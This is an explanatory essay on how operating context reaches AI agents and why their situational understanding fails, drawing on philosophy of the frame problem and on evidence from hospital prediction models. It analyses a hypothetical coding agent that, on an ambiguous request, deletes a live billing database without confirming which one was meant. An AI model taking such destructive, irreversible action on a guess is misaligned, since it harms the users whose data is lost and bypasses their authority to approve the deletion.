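# Supplying Operating Context to AI Systems, and the Limits of Their Situational Understanding

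## What operating context is and how it reaches an AI system

Operating context is the set of facts about a task's place, time, people, rules and stakes that the right action depends on. An AI system can get these facts only from its training or from the input it receives when it acts. If neither supplies a fact, the system may well act anyway. This problem is most serious for agents, which are models that work through a task in steps by calling tools that can change things in the world. An agent can delete a file because of a wrong assumption before anyone has checked that assumption.

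In a hypothetical example, an engineer at a small company tells a coding agent to "clear out the old database". The company's server holds two databases that fit this description. `billing_2019` was created first. `billing_v2` replaced it for a few weeks last spring, until the migration failed and the team went back to `billing_2019`, which has handled every customer's payment since. The engineer means `billing_v2`. Anyone on the team would know that, but the request doesn't specify it, and the names make `billing_2019` look like the old one.

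Requests like this are common in software operations. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built test instructions around phrases such as "the old one" and "the stale config". Each phrase could refer to several things, so the agent has to confirm which one is meant or guess.

### What training supplies and what has to arrive later

*How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides what a model can draw on into parametric memory, which is stored in the model's weights during training, and the current context. Parametric memory covers much of the engineer's task, including the command that deletes a database, the habit of taking a backup first, and the convention that a higher version number usually replaces a lower one. That convention is wrong here because of the rollback, which happened inside one company,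 so the model will not learn about it from training on public text.

So the fact has to arrive at run time, as part of the model-visible context, which is the finite input the model receives at one step. The context window limits the size of that input and has to hold the model's response as well. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. Current flagship Claude models take up to a million tokens, which Anthropic says is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, so one sentence about a billing database is rarely left out for lack of room.

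The harness is the software around a model that puts together its input. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines it as the layer that mediates between a model and its environment. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as interpreting the available information and proposing actions, and the harness as assembling the context and managing the tool calls. The harness sends the model a system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions and comes before the user's messages. It often also sends a context file, such as AGENTS.md, which is a written guide to the project. The harness also offers tools, which are actions such as reading a file or running a command. Some tools perform retrieval, which means searching a store of documents or records and adding the results to the model's input.

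*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles the model's input. The user's request comes after a system message, the tool definitions, instructions for the model, a description of what the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any further instructions the user has stored, and a short note on the local environment, which gives the current folder and the type of command shell. The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the input and sends everything again, until the model returns a message instead. Codex keeps each request stateless, so at every step the model has only its weights and what the harness sent in that request.

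Anthropic's *Esplora la finestra di contesto*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, simulates a session in which about 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything: 4,200 of system prompt, 1,800 of project context file, 280 on the environment, and the rest notes, preferences and lists of tools and skills. The user's request takes 45 tokens. In the engineer's case, a model might receive the five words about a database along with a folder path and several thousand tokens on how to behave.

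The AI system could find out more. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that keep identifiers such as file paths and load the contents only when needed, using names, folder structure and timestamps as clues to what matters. An agent working that way could list the databases and check which one had connections in the past hour. If it went by the names instead, it could delete the wrong one. The same guide warns against prompts that "falsely assume shared context", which fairly describes the engineer's request.

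The harness can change results a great deal even when the model stays the same. Gertler and colleagues cite a set of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% (one task) in one harness and 12% (six tasks) in another. The comparison did not equalise computing effort, so it is weak evidence about context in particular. They also cite a more controlled comparison on 169 tasks, in which several harness changes made together raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72, but this does not show which change caused the improvement.

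### From deployment state to decision

Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, gives this arrangement a compact form. At any one step, a model is a probability distribution over decisions given the context it receives:

$$P_\theta(d \mid c)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $c$ for the model-visible context and $d$ for the decision, which may be a word, a chain of reasoning or a command that deletes a database. The expression has no term for the database itself, so facts about `billing_2019` can affect $d$ only through $\theta$ or $c$.

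Outside the model lies the deployment state: everything that could inform the decision, whether or not the model receives it. For the engineer's request it includes the server's connection logs, the chat thread in which the team agreed to roll back, and a wiki page that nobody has updated since. Qiu writes the step from state to context as a mapping, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$c = I(x; B_c)$$

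The deployment state is $x$, the machinery that gathers, encodes and selects from it is $I$, and the budget for that machinery is $B_c$. Qiu separates this budget from the money spent on training and from the computing a model uses to reason through a single decision. To credit an improvement to better context, an experimenter has to hold those other two budgets fixed and vary only $B_c$.

*Context Scaling* is a position paper with a literature survey and reports no experiments. It categorizes failures but does not measure how often they occur. Qiu writes that there would be no reason to treat context as a separate line of work if putting more resources into it did not improve results with the model and the amount of thinking held fixed.

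### Four points of failure

The only record of the rollback may be in a private chat channel that the agent cannot open, or only the engineer may know about it. Qiu calls this an availability failure, and a bigger context window does not help. Giving the agent a tool that can reach the channel or permission to use that tool would help, as would having it ask the engineer.

In a fidelity failure, a fact is lost or distorted on its way to the model. Suppose the engineer explained the rollback at the start of a long session. As the context window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. A summary such as "billing moved to v2, old database due for removal" would lose the one detail that mattered. Anthropic's engineering guide warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance only becomes clear later. According to Anthropic's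 Claude Code glossary, the project's main context file survives compaction because the harness rereads it from disk, but instructions given only in conversation may not. Stale records also cause fidelity failures. For example, a wiki page last edited during the migration would list `billing_2019` as retired.

Selection failure occurs when a fact is intact and available but doesn't enter the model's context, or enters too late or in a bad place. A search for "old database" might return three other documents and leave out the migration notes. Conditional loading can produce the same result. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation describes rules that load only when the model reads, writes or edits a matching file. If a warning were tied to the billing folder this way, it would never load for an agent that went straight to the database from the command line.

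In a utilization failure, the model receives the sentence "`billing_2019` takes live payments" word for word, but the agent deletes `billing_2019` anyway. Qiu assigns availability, fidelity and selection mainly to the infrastructure and utilization mainly to the model, but concedes that the division isn't sharp, since a model may use a sentence near the top of its input and miss the same sentence in the middle of a long log. Gertler and colleagues conclude that written guidance only gives the model more context, and that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion. For example, a permission setting that blocks deletion of `billing_2019` works whether or not the model uses the sentence.

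All of these end with the same deleted database, so an investigator cannot tell which one occurred without a record of the exact input at the step where the agent chose its target. The distinction matters because each cause needs a different remedy. A stronger model does not supply a missing permission, and a better search index does not help if the model overlooks what the search returned. Qiu expects that as models improve, help with encoding and selecting will often lose value, while access to current facts will keep its value wherever a task depends on them. This seems plausible for the engineer's request, because a stronger model may well try to check the connection logs but still cannot open them without permission.

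### What a piece of context is worth

Qiu measures the worth of a piece of context by what happens to outcomes when an experimenter puts it in:

$$V(c; b) = E[U \mid c] - E[U \mid b]$$

$U$ is the utility of the whole run, a score for how well things turned out. $E$ is the expected value, in practice an average over many runs. The baseline $b$ is another input, which the experimenter has to state. The formula refers to a controlled swap of one input for another, so comparing runs that happened to differ is not enough.

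For example, suppose deleting `billing_v2` scores +10 and deleting `billing_2019` scores −100. For simplicity, assume the agent always deletes one or the other.

| Added to the input | Stated baseline | Runs that delete the live database | Expected utility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note that `billing_2019` takes live payments | The request and the two names | 50% falls to 5% | −45 rises to 4.5 | +49.5 |
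| The same note | The request, the names and the connection logs | 10% falls to 5% | −1 rises to 4.5 | +5.5 |
| The stale wiki page | The request and the two names | 50% rises to 90% | −45 falls to −89 | −44 |

The same note adds 49.5 or 5.5 depending on what the model already had, so a claim about how much a piece of context adds means little unless it states the baseline.

The stale wiki page has negative value, which standard decision theory might seem to rule out. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* recounts the classic result, a 1967 theorem of Good's: costless evidence cannot reduce a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also lists its conditions, among them that the agent's actions do not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version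 for an agent that draws on parts of its own history. The core of the proof is short. A decision-maker with extra information can always take the action it would have taken without it, so choosing after learning is on average at least as good as choosing before:

$$E[\max_a Q(a)] \ge \max_a E[Q(a)]$$

where $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ in light of the information. Both results concern an ideal reasoner, who would discount a wiki page of unknown age by just the right amount and then pick the best action. Language models come with no such guarantee. Qiu notes that additional material can lower task utility, and Anthropic reports that accurate recall declines across all models as the input grows.

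The note is worth 49.5 to the agent in the table's top row, but the same fact would be worth only 10 to an ideal reasoner. An ideal reasoner who thought the two databases equally likely to be the target would delete neither, because deleting one at random is worth −45 on average and leaving both alone is worth 0. Learning which one to delete would raise the result from 0 to 10. Most of the note's value to the agent comes from preventing a guess the agent should never have made.

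*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) turns the same comparison into a rule for when to seek information before acting:

$$R(q) - E[R(q')] > \lambda k$$

$R(q)$ is the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve given its present beliefs $q$, $R(q')$ is the same quantity once it has the answer, $k$ is the time or other resources needed to get the answer, and $\lambda$ converts $k$ into units of loss. For the ideal reasoner with the two databases, the left side is 10. Asking the engineer is worthwhile if the answer is reliable and $\lambda k$ is less than 10, and asking "which one?" takes very little time or effort.

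### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show whether real systems fail in these ways, and how badly, but they support different conclusions. Theoretical arguments, such as Qiu's, can show what follows from their assumptions but not how often failures occur. Studies of deployed systems, such as prediction models in hospitals, document losses under real conditions, but patients, equipment and routines may all change at once between hospitals. Accident reports follow a single chain of events closely, with stakes that no laboratory would reproduce, but they cannot provide a failure rate because investigators write them in response to something going wrong. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause by changing one kind of information while keeping the intended task the same, as Huang and colleagues do with separate gaps in a task's goal, context and constraints. Their weakness is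 that researchers choose the tasks partly because a program can check the result.

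## The argument that context can never be fully written down

The engineer's agent lacked one fact about a rollback, which anyone on the team could have typed in a few seconds. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that cases like this make the problem look easier than it is. They argue that there is no end to the facts a sensible action might depend on, that people know many of these facts without ever putting them into words, and that a machine that works from what people have written will always fall short. The argument grew out of a technical difficulty in logic.

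### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of AI based on formal logic, tried to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. The proof failed because their premises did not guarantee that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number, so they had to add a premise saying so. They used the name "frame problem" for the difficulty of stating in logic what an action changes without also having to state everything it leaves unchanged.

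*The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a smaller example with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Any person would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. The rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because neither includes the fact that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. Adding that fact as a statement, known as a frame axiom, fixes the example, but a world with $M$ actions and $N$ properties needs almost $M \times N$ frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000, almost all of them trivial.

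A more concise approach is to assume that an action doesn't change a property unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion. The rule requires removing conclusions when there are exceptions, such as the conclusion that an object keeps its colour when moved, if someone moves it into a pot of paint. Researchers spent much of the 1980s and 1990s building logics that allow this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia now describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

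McCarthy and Hayes also noticed a related difficulty, which later writers call the qualification problem. The telephone call will fail if someone has torn out the page or inked over the number, or if the phone system is down. A programmer can exclude each of these possibilities, but someone can always think of another. Default rules help here too, since a program can assume the call will go through unless it has information to the contrary. Someone still has to give the program that information, which nobody did in the engineer's case.

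### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

Philosophers including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor saw a wider problem behind the technical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains it with a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot has to update its record of the cup's location, and of the spoon's if there was one in the cup, but not its record of the room temperature. If it stored as many facts as a person knows, checking all of them after every movement would take far too long. It should check only the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on the task. The robot's new ability to fill the cup matters for making tea, while the bare patch of shelf matters for cleaning the cupboard. Fodor held that there is no way to rule any fact out in advance, and called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

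Fast search does not remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to suspect that the two matter. Similarly, the engineer's agent could determine which database is live from the connection logs, but it first has to identify the logs as relevant.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus centred his long-running criticism of the AI of his day on the problem of how a program could tell which facts are relevant. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls a proposal by Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT. Minsky wanted to give programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that a program would first have to recognize that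 it was at a birthday party. To do that, it would need another description listing the facts that matter for recognizing parties, and it would need yet another to recognize when that one applied, and so on without end.

Dreyfus also argued that human experts can recognize a relevant fact without having listed it beforehand. Someone betting on a horse race normally considers the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition. But the result occasionally depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. Experienced bettors see that such a fact matters when they come across it. Dreyfus held that even experts who can state their rules cannot state how they know when a rule applies. An engineer might tell a new colleague never to delete a database that has had connections this week, but be unable to list the exceptions.

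The regress is a serious objection to any program that identifies its situation from a stored list. It is a weaker objection to a system that learns to respond to situations without consulting a list, which is roughly how Dreyfus thought people escape the regress. People in a classroom that gets too warm open a window without considering the chalk dust in the corners, because experience has shaped what they notice. Neural networks also acquire their responses through training, but that does not prove the responses are the right ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think the frame problem arises for networks as well.

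### McCarthy's logic of contexts

McCarthy treated dependence on context as an engineering problem. *Context in Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the motive with the example of MYCIN, an early medical program that recommended treatments for infections. To handle a patient with alarming dehydration, the program would have to consider the circumstances of the treatment as well as the infection. Small additions like this often forced programmers to redesign part of a system. In *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), McCarthy proposed that programs record the context in which each statement holds. His basic formula, $\mathrm{ist}(c, p)$, means that proposition $p$ is true in context $c$. For example, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, but in the context of US legal history Holmes is a Supreme Court justice.

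The formulas that do most of the work connect one context to another. McCarthy calls them lifting relations, and one of the examples concerns a wire in a microwave oven:

$$\forall t\,\big[\mathrm{ist}(c_{\text{wire117}}(t),\ \text{signal}=0)\ \equiv\ \text{door-open}(t)\big]$$

At every time $t$, the signal on wire 117 is 0 exactly when the oven door is open. If the signal is 0 at time 331, then $\mathrm{ist}(c_{\text{wire117}}(331),\ \text{signal}=0)$ holds, and substituting 331 for $t$ gives $\text{door-open}(331)$. Without this rule, the program could not infer anything about the door from the signal.

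The same notation would have helped with the stale wiki page about the billing databases. A program could store "`billing_2019` is retired" as true in the context of the migration week, and it would have no basis for acting on that statement today without a rule lifting it into the present. McCarthy gives the practical example of a program that compares jet engine prices in an Air Force database and a General Electric one, where the prices rest on different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. The program would translate both into a third context, in which every price is listed with what it includes.

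McCarthy's scheme also has a regress, since every statement about a context belongs to some outer context, but McCarthy calls it harmless. A program can reason inside one context and step outside only when it has cause to. Dreyfus's regress is more serious because the program must reach the end of it before it can recognize anything. The logic of contexts can therefore record a context that someone has already identified, but it leaves open how a program would find out which context it is in. McCarthy accepts that nobody can list all the assumptions that participants in a conversation share, and calls the question of when a system should step outside its context "entirely an open subject".

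R. V. Guha built contexts of this kind into Cyc, a very large attempt to write common sense down in logical form. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls Cyc's results rather unimpressive for the resources spent on it. Those results suggest that writing common sense out by hand is a poor way to get it into a machine, though one disappointing project does not prove the task impossible.

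### Dourish and context as something people do

A different objection came from the study of how people use technology. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), the computer scientist Paul Dourish examined "context-aware" devices, which sense things such as location and who is nearby and adjust to them. He found that their designers shared four assumptions: context is a kind of information, a designer can define in advance what it includes, this stays the same from one occasion to the next, and context is separate from the activity within it.

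Dourish rejects all four. In his account, a fact becomes context only by being relevant to some activity, what is relevant changes as the activity goes on, and the people involved settle it between them. Two people talking about a book may ignore where they are until one remarks that the place is too public, which makes the location the subject of the conversation.

This counts heavily against any fixed list of context fields. A designer might well have given the engineer's agent the server's name and the time of day, but would have been very unlikely to include "which database looks older than it is". That fact became important only when the engineer typed the word "old". Dourish's argument is much weaker against stating a fact once it is needed. If the agent had asked which database the engineer meant, a one-word answer would have been enough, and Dourish thinks people establish context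 through exchanges like that.

### Denning and Arquilla's case for human judgement

Peter Denning and John Arquilla drew a practical conclusion from this tradition in 2022, in *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM. Their case comes down to six steps:

1. Good judgement depends on a "background of obviousness": things that people know but have never stated.
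2. Nobody can turn what nobody has stated into rules for a machine.
3. A machine has only what its designers and its training put into it, and a neural network stops changing when its training ends.
4. Therefore a machine cannot read the context in which people are using it, or notice that it is the wrong one.
5. People can read context.
6. Therefore people must supply the judgement, and machines should supply speed and search.

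The opening premise is right, but "background" covers two different kinds of knowledge. Denning and Arquilla compare background to ancestral knowledge that communities pass down through practices and stories. The value of customers' payment records is common knowledge of this sort. The rollback of `billing_v2` is the other kind, because it was obvious to only one team and only since last spring.

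Common knowledge no longer has to be stated as rules for machines to acquire it, because language models can learn it from ordinary text. People rarely write down that someone who takes an umbrella expects rain, but many stories make sense only if that is so, and a model trained to predict text can pick up the connection from them.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested 13 models on a version of the relevance problem. Each model played a city guide directing a visitor to the library and received ten facts, including a broken-down car, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. It had to say which facts affected the route, then revise the route when a path closed and the visitor decided to go on to a museum. Several commercial models scored consistently high, while results for the small open models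 varied. The evidence is modest because Oka used a single scenario, five trials per model and a scoring scheme designed for the study. The prompt also contained all ten facts, so the test measured how well models sort facts by relevance, not what they do when a fact is missing.

*ProRAC* (2025) reports less favourable results. It tested language models on problems about the effects of actions and found that they made familiar kinds of errors: losing track of what an action leaves unchanged, missing its indirect effects, and overlooking its preconditions. Newer models have since overtaken those tested in both studies. Even so, the results are consistent with the view that models have absorbed much of the background but apply it unevenly.

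The premise about fixed networks fails to distinguish a model's weights from its input. Denning and Arquilla argue that a network cannot adapt to a new situation in time because retraining is too slow. But a language model can act on a log entry that is one second old without any change to its weights. They also describe the frame problem as the tendency of AI systems to make mistakes in contexts for which nobody programmed or trained them, and write that no good solution exists. They cite an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry. These mistakes are closer to what engineers call distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

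What survives is a narrower claim about facts that are private, local or newer than the training data, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose that two companies each have a `billing_2019` and a `billing_v2`, and that an agent receives exactly the same input at both. Company A completed its migration, so `billing_v2` is live there. Company B rolled its migration back, so `billing_2019` is live. Because the input $c$ is the same, the agent deletes `billing_2019` with the same probability $a$ at both companies, and `billing_v2` with the same probability $b$. Therefore:

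$$P(\text{live database lost at A}) + P(\text{live database lost at B}) = b + a$$

If the agent always deletes one or the other, the sum is 1. An agent that trusts version numbers might have $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.05$, which makes it fairly safe at Company A and disastrous at Company B. Better general knowledge can shift the risk towards the rarer kind of company, which helps on average, but the sum stays at 1. The sum falls only if the agent, given this input, sometimes looks further or asks instead of deleting anything.

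A human contractor on the first day of the job, with the same message and no access to the team's history, would be in the same position. So the premise that people can read context holds only for people who have access to the relevant facts and time to think about them. In Denning and Arquilla's own leading example, the drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, the operator by their account had a doubt and no time to resolve it.

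The claim that a machine cannot notice it is in the wrong context is true when its input is the same as it would be in the right context. If the machine can access evidence of the difference, such as a connection log, it can notice, and researchers can measure how often models do.

Denning and Arquilla end with four principles for pairing people with machines. Designers should give people the tasks that need a sense of context and machines the tasks that can be automated; use machine searches to offset human blind spots and biases; use machines to run simulations and let people decide which of the possible futures they want; and test every system under the conditions in which it will operate. The advice on testing is sound even if the rest of the argument fails. The division of labour is harder to defend because it is based on the idea that people are sensitive to context and machines are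 not. In the database case, the engineer should supply the missing fact because they know it and approve the deletion because they have the authority to, and both reasons would hold even if machines could understand context.

### A reply on Dreyfus's behalf

A defender of Dreyfus can accept all of this and still have a good argument, because looking further and asking both take judgement. The agent could check the connection logs, the chat history, the backup schedule and a thousand other things, but it would be useless if it asked about all of them. It has to sense that the usual assumptions may not hold for this request, even though they held for the last fifty. The bettor needs the same skill to see that goldenrod matters. The defender can therefore say that giving a model more tools only moves the relevance problem to the choice of which tool to use.

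The defender can also explain why text might not teach this skill. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that claims about the linguistic abilities of language models depend on two unfounded assumptions: that a language is a distinct and complete thing that a model could capture, and that data can capture everything that matters in it. Dreyfus ultimately held that things show up as relevant to people because of their needs, bodies and culture, so a machine would need a detailed model of a body and motivations like ours. *Can Machines Be in Language?*, a 2024 article in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that people care about getting things right, while machines "do not and cannot care". For example, an engineer who would have to explain the loss of every customer's payment records has a reason to hesitate that a language model may lack.

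Schuering and Schmid conclude in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024) that recent AI has come closer to disproving Dreyfus but has not quite done so. They add that his statements are hard to argue against because they are open-ended. One of their examples of contextual awareness is a voice assistant that uses the user's location to answer a question about traffic. This example would not have persuaded Dreyfus, because the assistant's designers had decided beforehand that location was relevant.

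The point about choosing what to check seems the strongest part of the reply, because it predicts that agents will fail even when every fact they need is available to them. The point about caring is harder to assess. Experiments can detect whether a lack of care makes an agent check less often before it deletes things. If it doesn't change what the agent does, it may matter a great deal to the philosophy of mind, but it has no practical effect.

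### Where argument gives out

Arguments can show that no list written in advance will cover everything that might matter in an open-ended setting. McCarthy, Dreyfus and Dourish all accept something close to this, though they agree on little else. This does not mean people can never write down enough for a particular task. The full context of the engineer's request may well be endless, but one sentence saying that `billing_2019` takes live payments would have prevented the loss if the agent had used it.

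How often someone could easily have supplied the decisive fact is an empirical question, and so is how often an agent uses the facts it has. The case for leaving judgement to people also depends on whether a busy engineer opens the connection logs before deleting a database more often than an agent does, and none of these papers compares the two.

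## Why patterns learned in one setting fail in another: the evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have produced a lot of evidence on what happens when a model lacks a fact about its surroundings. Hundreds of hospitals run the same prediction software, but their patients, equipment and routines differ, and what later happens to each patient shows whether the prediction was right. Most of these models are far simpler than the engineer's coding agent. They calculate a risk score from entries in a patient's record and cannot ask questions or look anything up, so they cannot use a fact that the record leaves out.

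### How an unrecorded fact changes the pattern

Let $x$ be what a model receives about a patient, $y$ the outcome it predicts, and $z$ a fact missing from the record, such as whether the patient went straight to intensive care. A model trained on $x$ and $y$ alone learns, at best:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

Here $P(y \mid x, z)$ is the chance of the outcome for such a patient in circumstance $z$, and $P(z \mid x)$ is how often patients like this one were in that circumstance. The model learns only the sum, which is usually different at a hospital where $P(z \mid x)$ is different, even if every treatment works equally well there.

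Suppose, using invented numbers, that pneumonia patients who also have asthma die 5% of the time if they go straight to intensive care and 25% of the time if they don't. At a hospital that sends 95% of them there, the overall death rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%, and a model trained at that hospital will predict a 6% risk for these patients. At a hospital that sends only 20% of them to intensive care, the death rate is 21%, but the model still predicts 6%.

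The remedy depends on whether $z$ varied in the training data. It did here, because 5% of the patients stayed out of intensive care. If the hospital records which patients these were, a new model can use intensive care status as an input, estimate the two death rates separately and give the right figure at either hospital. But doctors chose which patients stayed out, and they may have picked the mildest cases. The recorded death rate of 25% would then understate the risk to other patients of going without intensive care.

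If every patient with asthma had gone to intensive care, recording that they went would add the same entry for each of them. No amount of such data can show what happens to these patients without intensive care. The model would still make a prediction for an asthma patient who did not go, but it would be extrapolating. The hospital would need records from somewhere with a different routine, or a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous.

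The formula also fits the two billing databases, with the pair of names as $x$ and the rollback as $z$.

### Asthma as a protective factor

Something very like the asthma example happened in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that acted on the rule would have sent patients with asthma home, without the care that had lowered their risk.

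Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the team judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. The regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it. The team also knew ways to correct the networks on asthma, but they worried because nobody could read a network to find out what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective.

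Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model that was more accurate on the records of 14,199 of these patients, and the asthma pattern was still there. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspect the same cause. Patients had a lower predicted risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. The doctors' judgement affects the records throughout, and a model can learn those effects without any information about how the doctors reached it.

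The usual accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Developers set aside some patients, train the model on the rest, and check its predictions on the first group. But the patients with asthma in the test group had also gone to intensive care, so the dangerous rule made the model's predictions more accurate on the test. In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the original model correct for a health insurer but in need of repair before anyone used it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die given the usual care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone is about to change that care. The decisive context here is therefore what the prediction is for.

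### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

With asthma, the training data favoured the wrong pattern. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined cases where the data favour no single pattern. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Which of these models a developer gets can depend on the random numbers used to set the network's starting weights.

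One of their experiments used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, built on records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions of it, using three types of network and five random starting points for each. On ordinary test data the versions scored almost the same, between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of accuracy for rare events.

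They then altered the test records by shifting the time of day of every entry and removing blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Doctors diagnose the injury from creatinine levels in the blood. Most patients have these measured in a routine morning round, while those who need closer watching have extra samples taken at other hours. The hour of a test therefore reflects how worried the staff were, but also staffing and ward routines, which vary between hospitals. On the altered records, the scores fell and spread further apart. The alterations changed the decisions of two networks that differed only in their random starting point, but mostly for different patients and times.

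A version trained without time stamps did as well as the others on the ordinary test, so a model did not need the staff's timetable to be accurate. But nothing in the training discouraged using it. The alteration was artificial, and D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that kidney function varies over the day, so some sensitivity to the time is legitimate. That does not explain why nearly identical networks differ so much in how sensitive they are.

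D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect with photographs of the retina. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, which differed only in their random starting point at the last stage of training. The models' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A clinic with that camera could have received a better or a worse model by chance, and could not have known which from the developer's test scores. They conclude that a result on such a test applies to the one trained model tested, not to the method that produced it.

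These networks were small by present standards and the experiments are six years old, but the reasoning does not depend on their size. If two patterns agree on all the available data, the data cannot determine which one a model should use.

### Base rates and what an alert is worth

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so sepsis is a popular target for prediction models. Researchers usually grade these models by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

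The AUROC measures ranking only. It does not depend on how common sepsis is or on the score at which the software alerts a nurse. Both matter a great deal on the ward, where the practical question is how often an alert is right. That share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. Sensitivity is the share of septic patients the model flags, specificity is the share of other patients it leaves alone, and $\pi$ is the share of all patients who have sepsis:

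$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

Take a model with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and use it at two hospitals with different rates of sepsis:

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital where 7.1% have sepsis | Hospital where 2.2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 71 | 22 |
| Correct alerts | 43 | 13 |
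| False alerts | 93 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 31% | 12% |

The model ranks patients equally well at both hospitals, but almost one in three of its alerts is right at the first, compared with about one in eight at the second. Staff at the second hospital would have good reason to start ignoring its alerts.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The two rates in that table come from hospitals that have used a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression with fixed weights, so every hospital received the same formula. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three independent studies with 922,754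 patients in total and found an AUROC of 0.65. One of the studies covered nine hospitals in a single network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54, close to chance, to 0.72. In another, at the University of Michigan, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

One likely reason for the poor results is that the formula used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order partly repeats the doctor's decision. This resembles the asthma problem, because the staff's judgement again appears in the record as a fact about the patient.

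Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, using the scores it produced in live operation. To compare the sites, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

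| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis (after exclusions) | 5.9% (4.1%) | 7.1% (6.4%) | 3.7% (3.5%) | 2.2% (1.8%) |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

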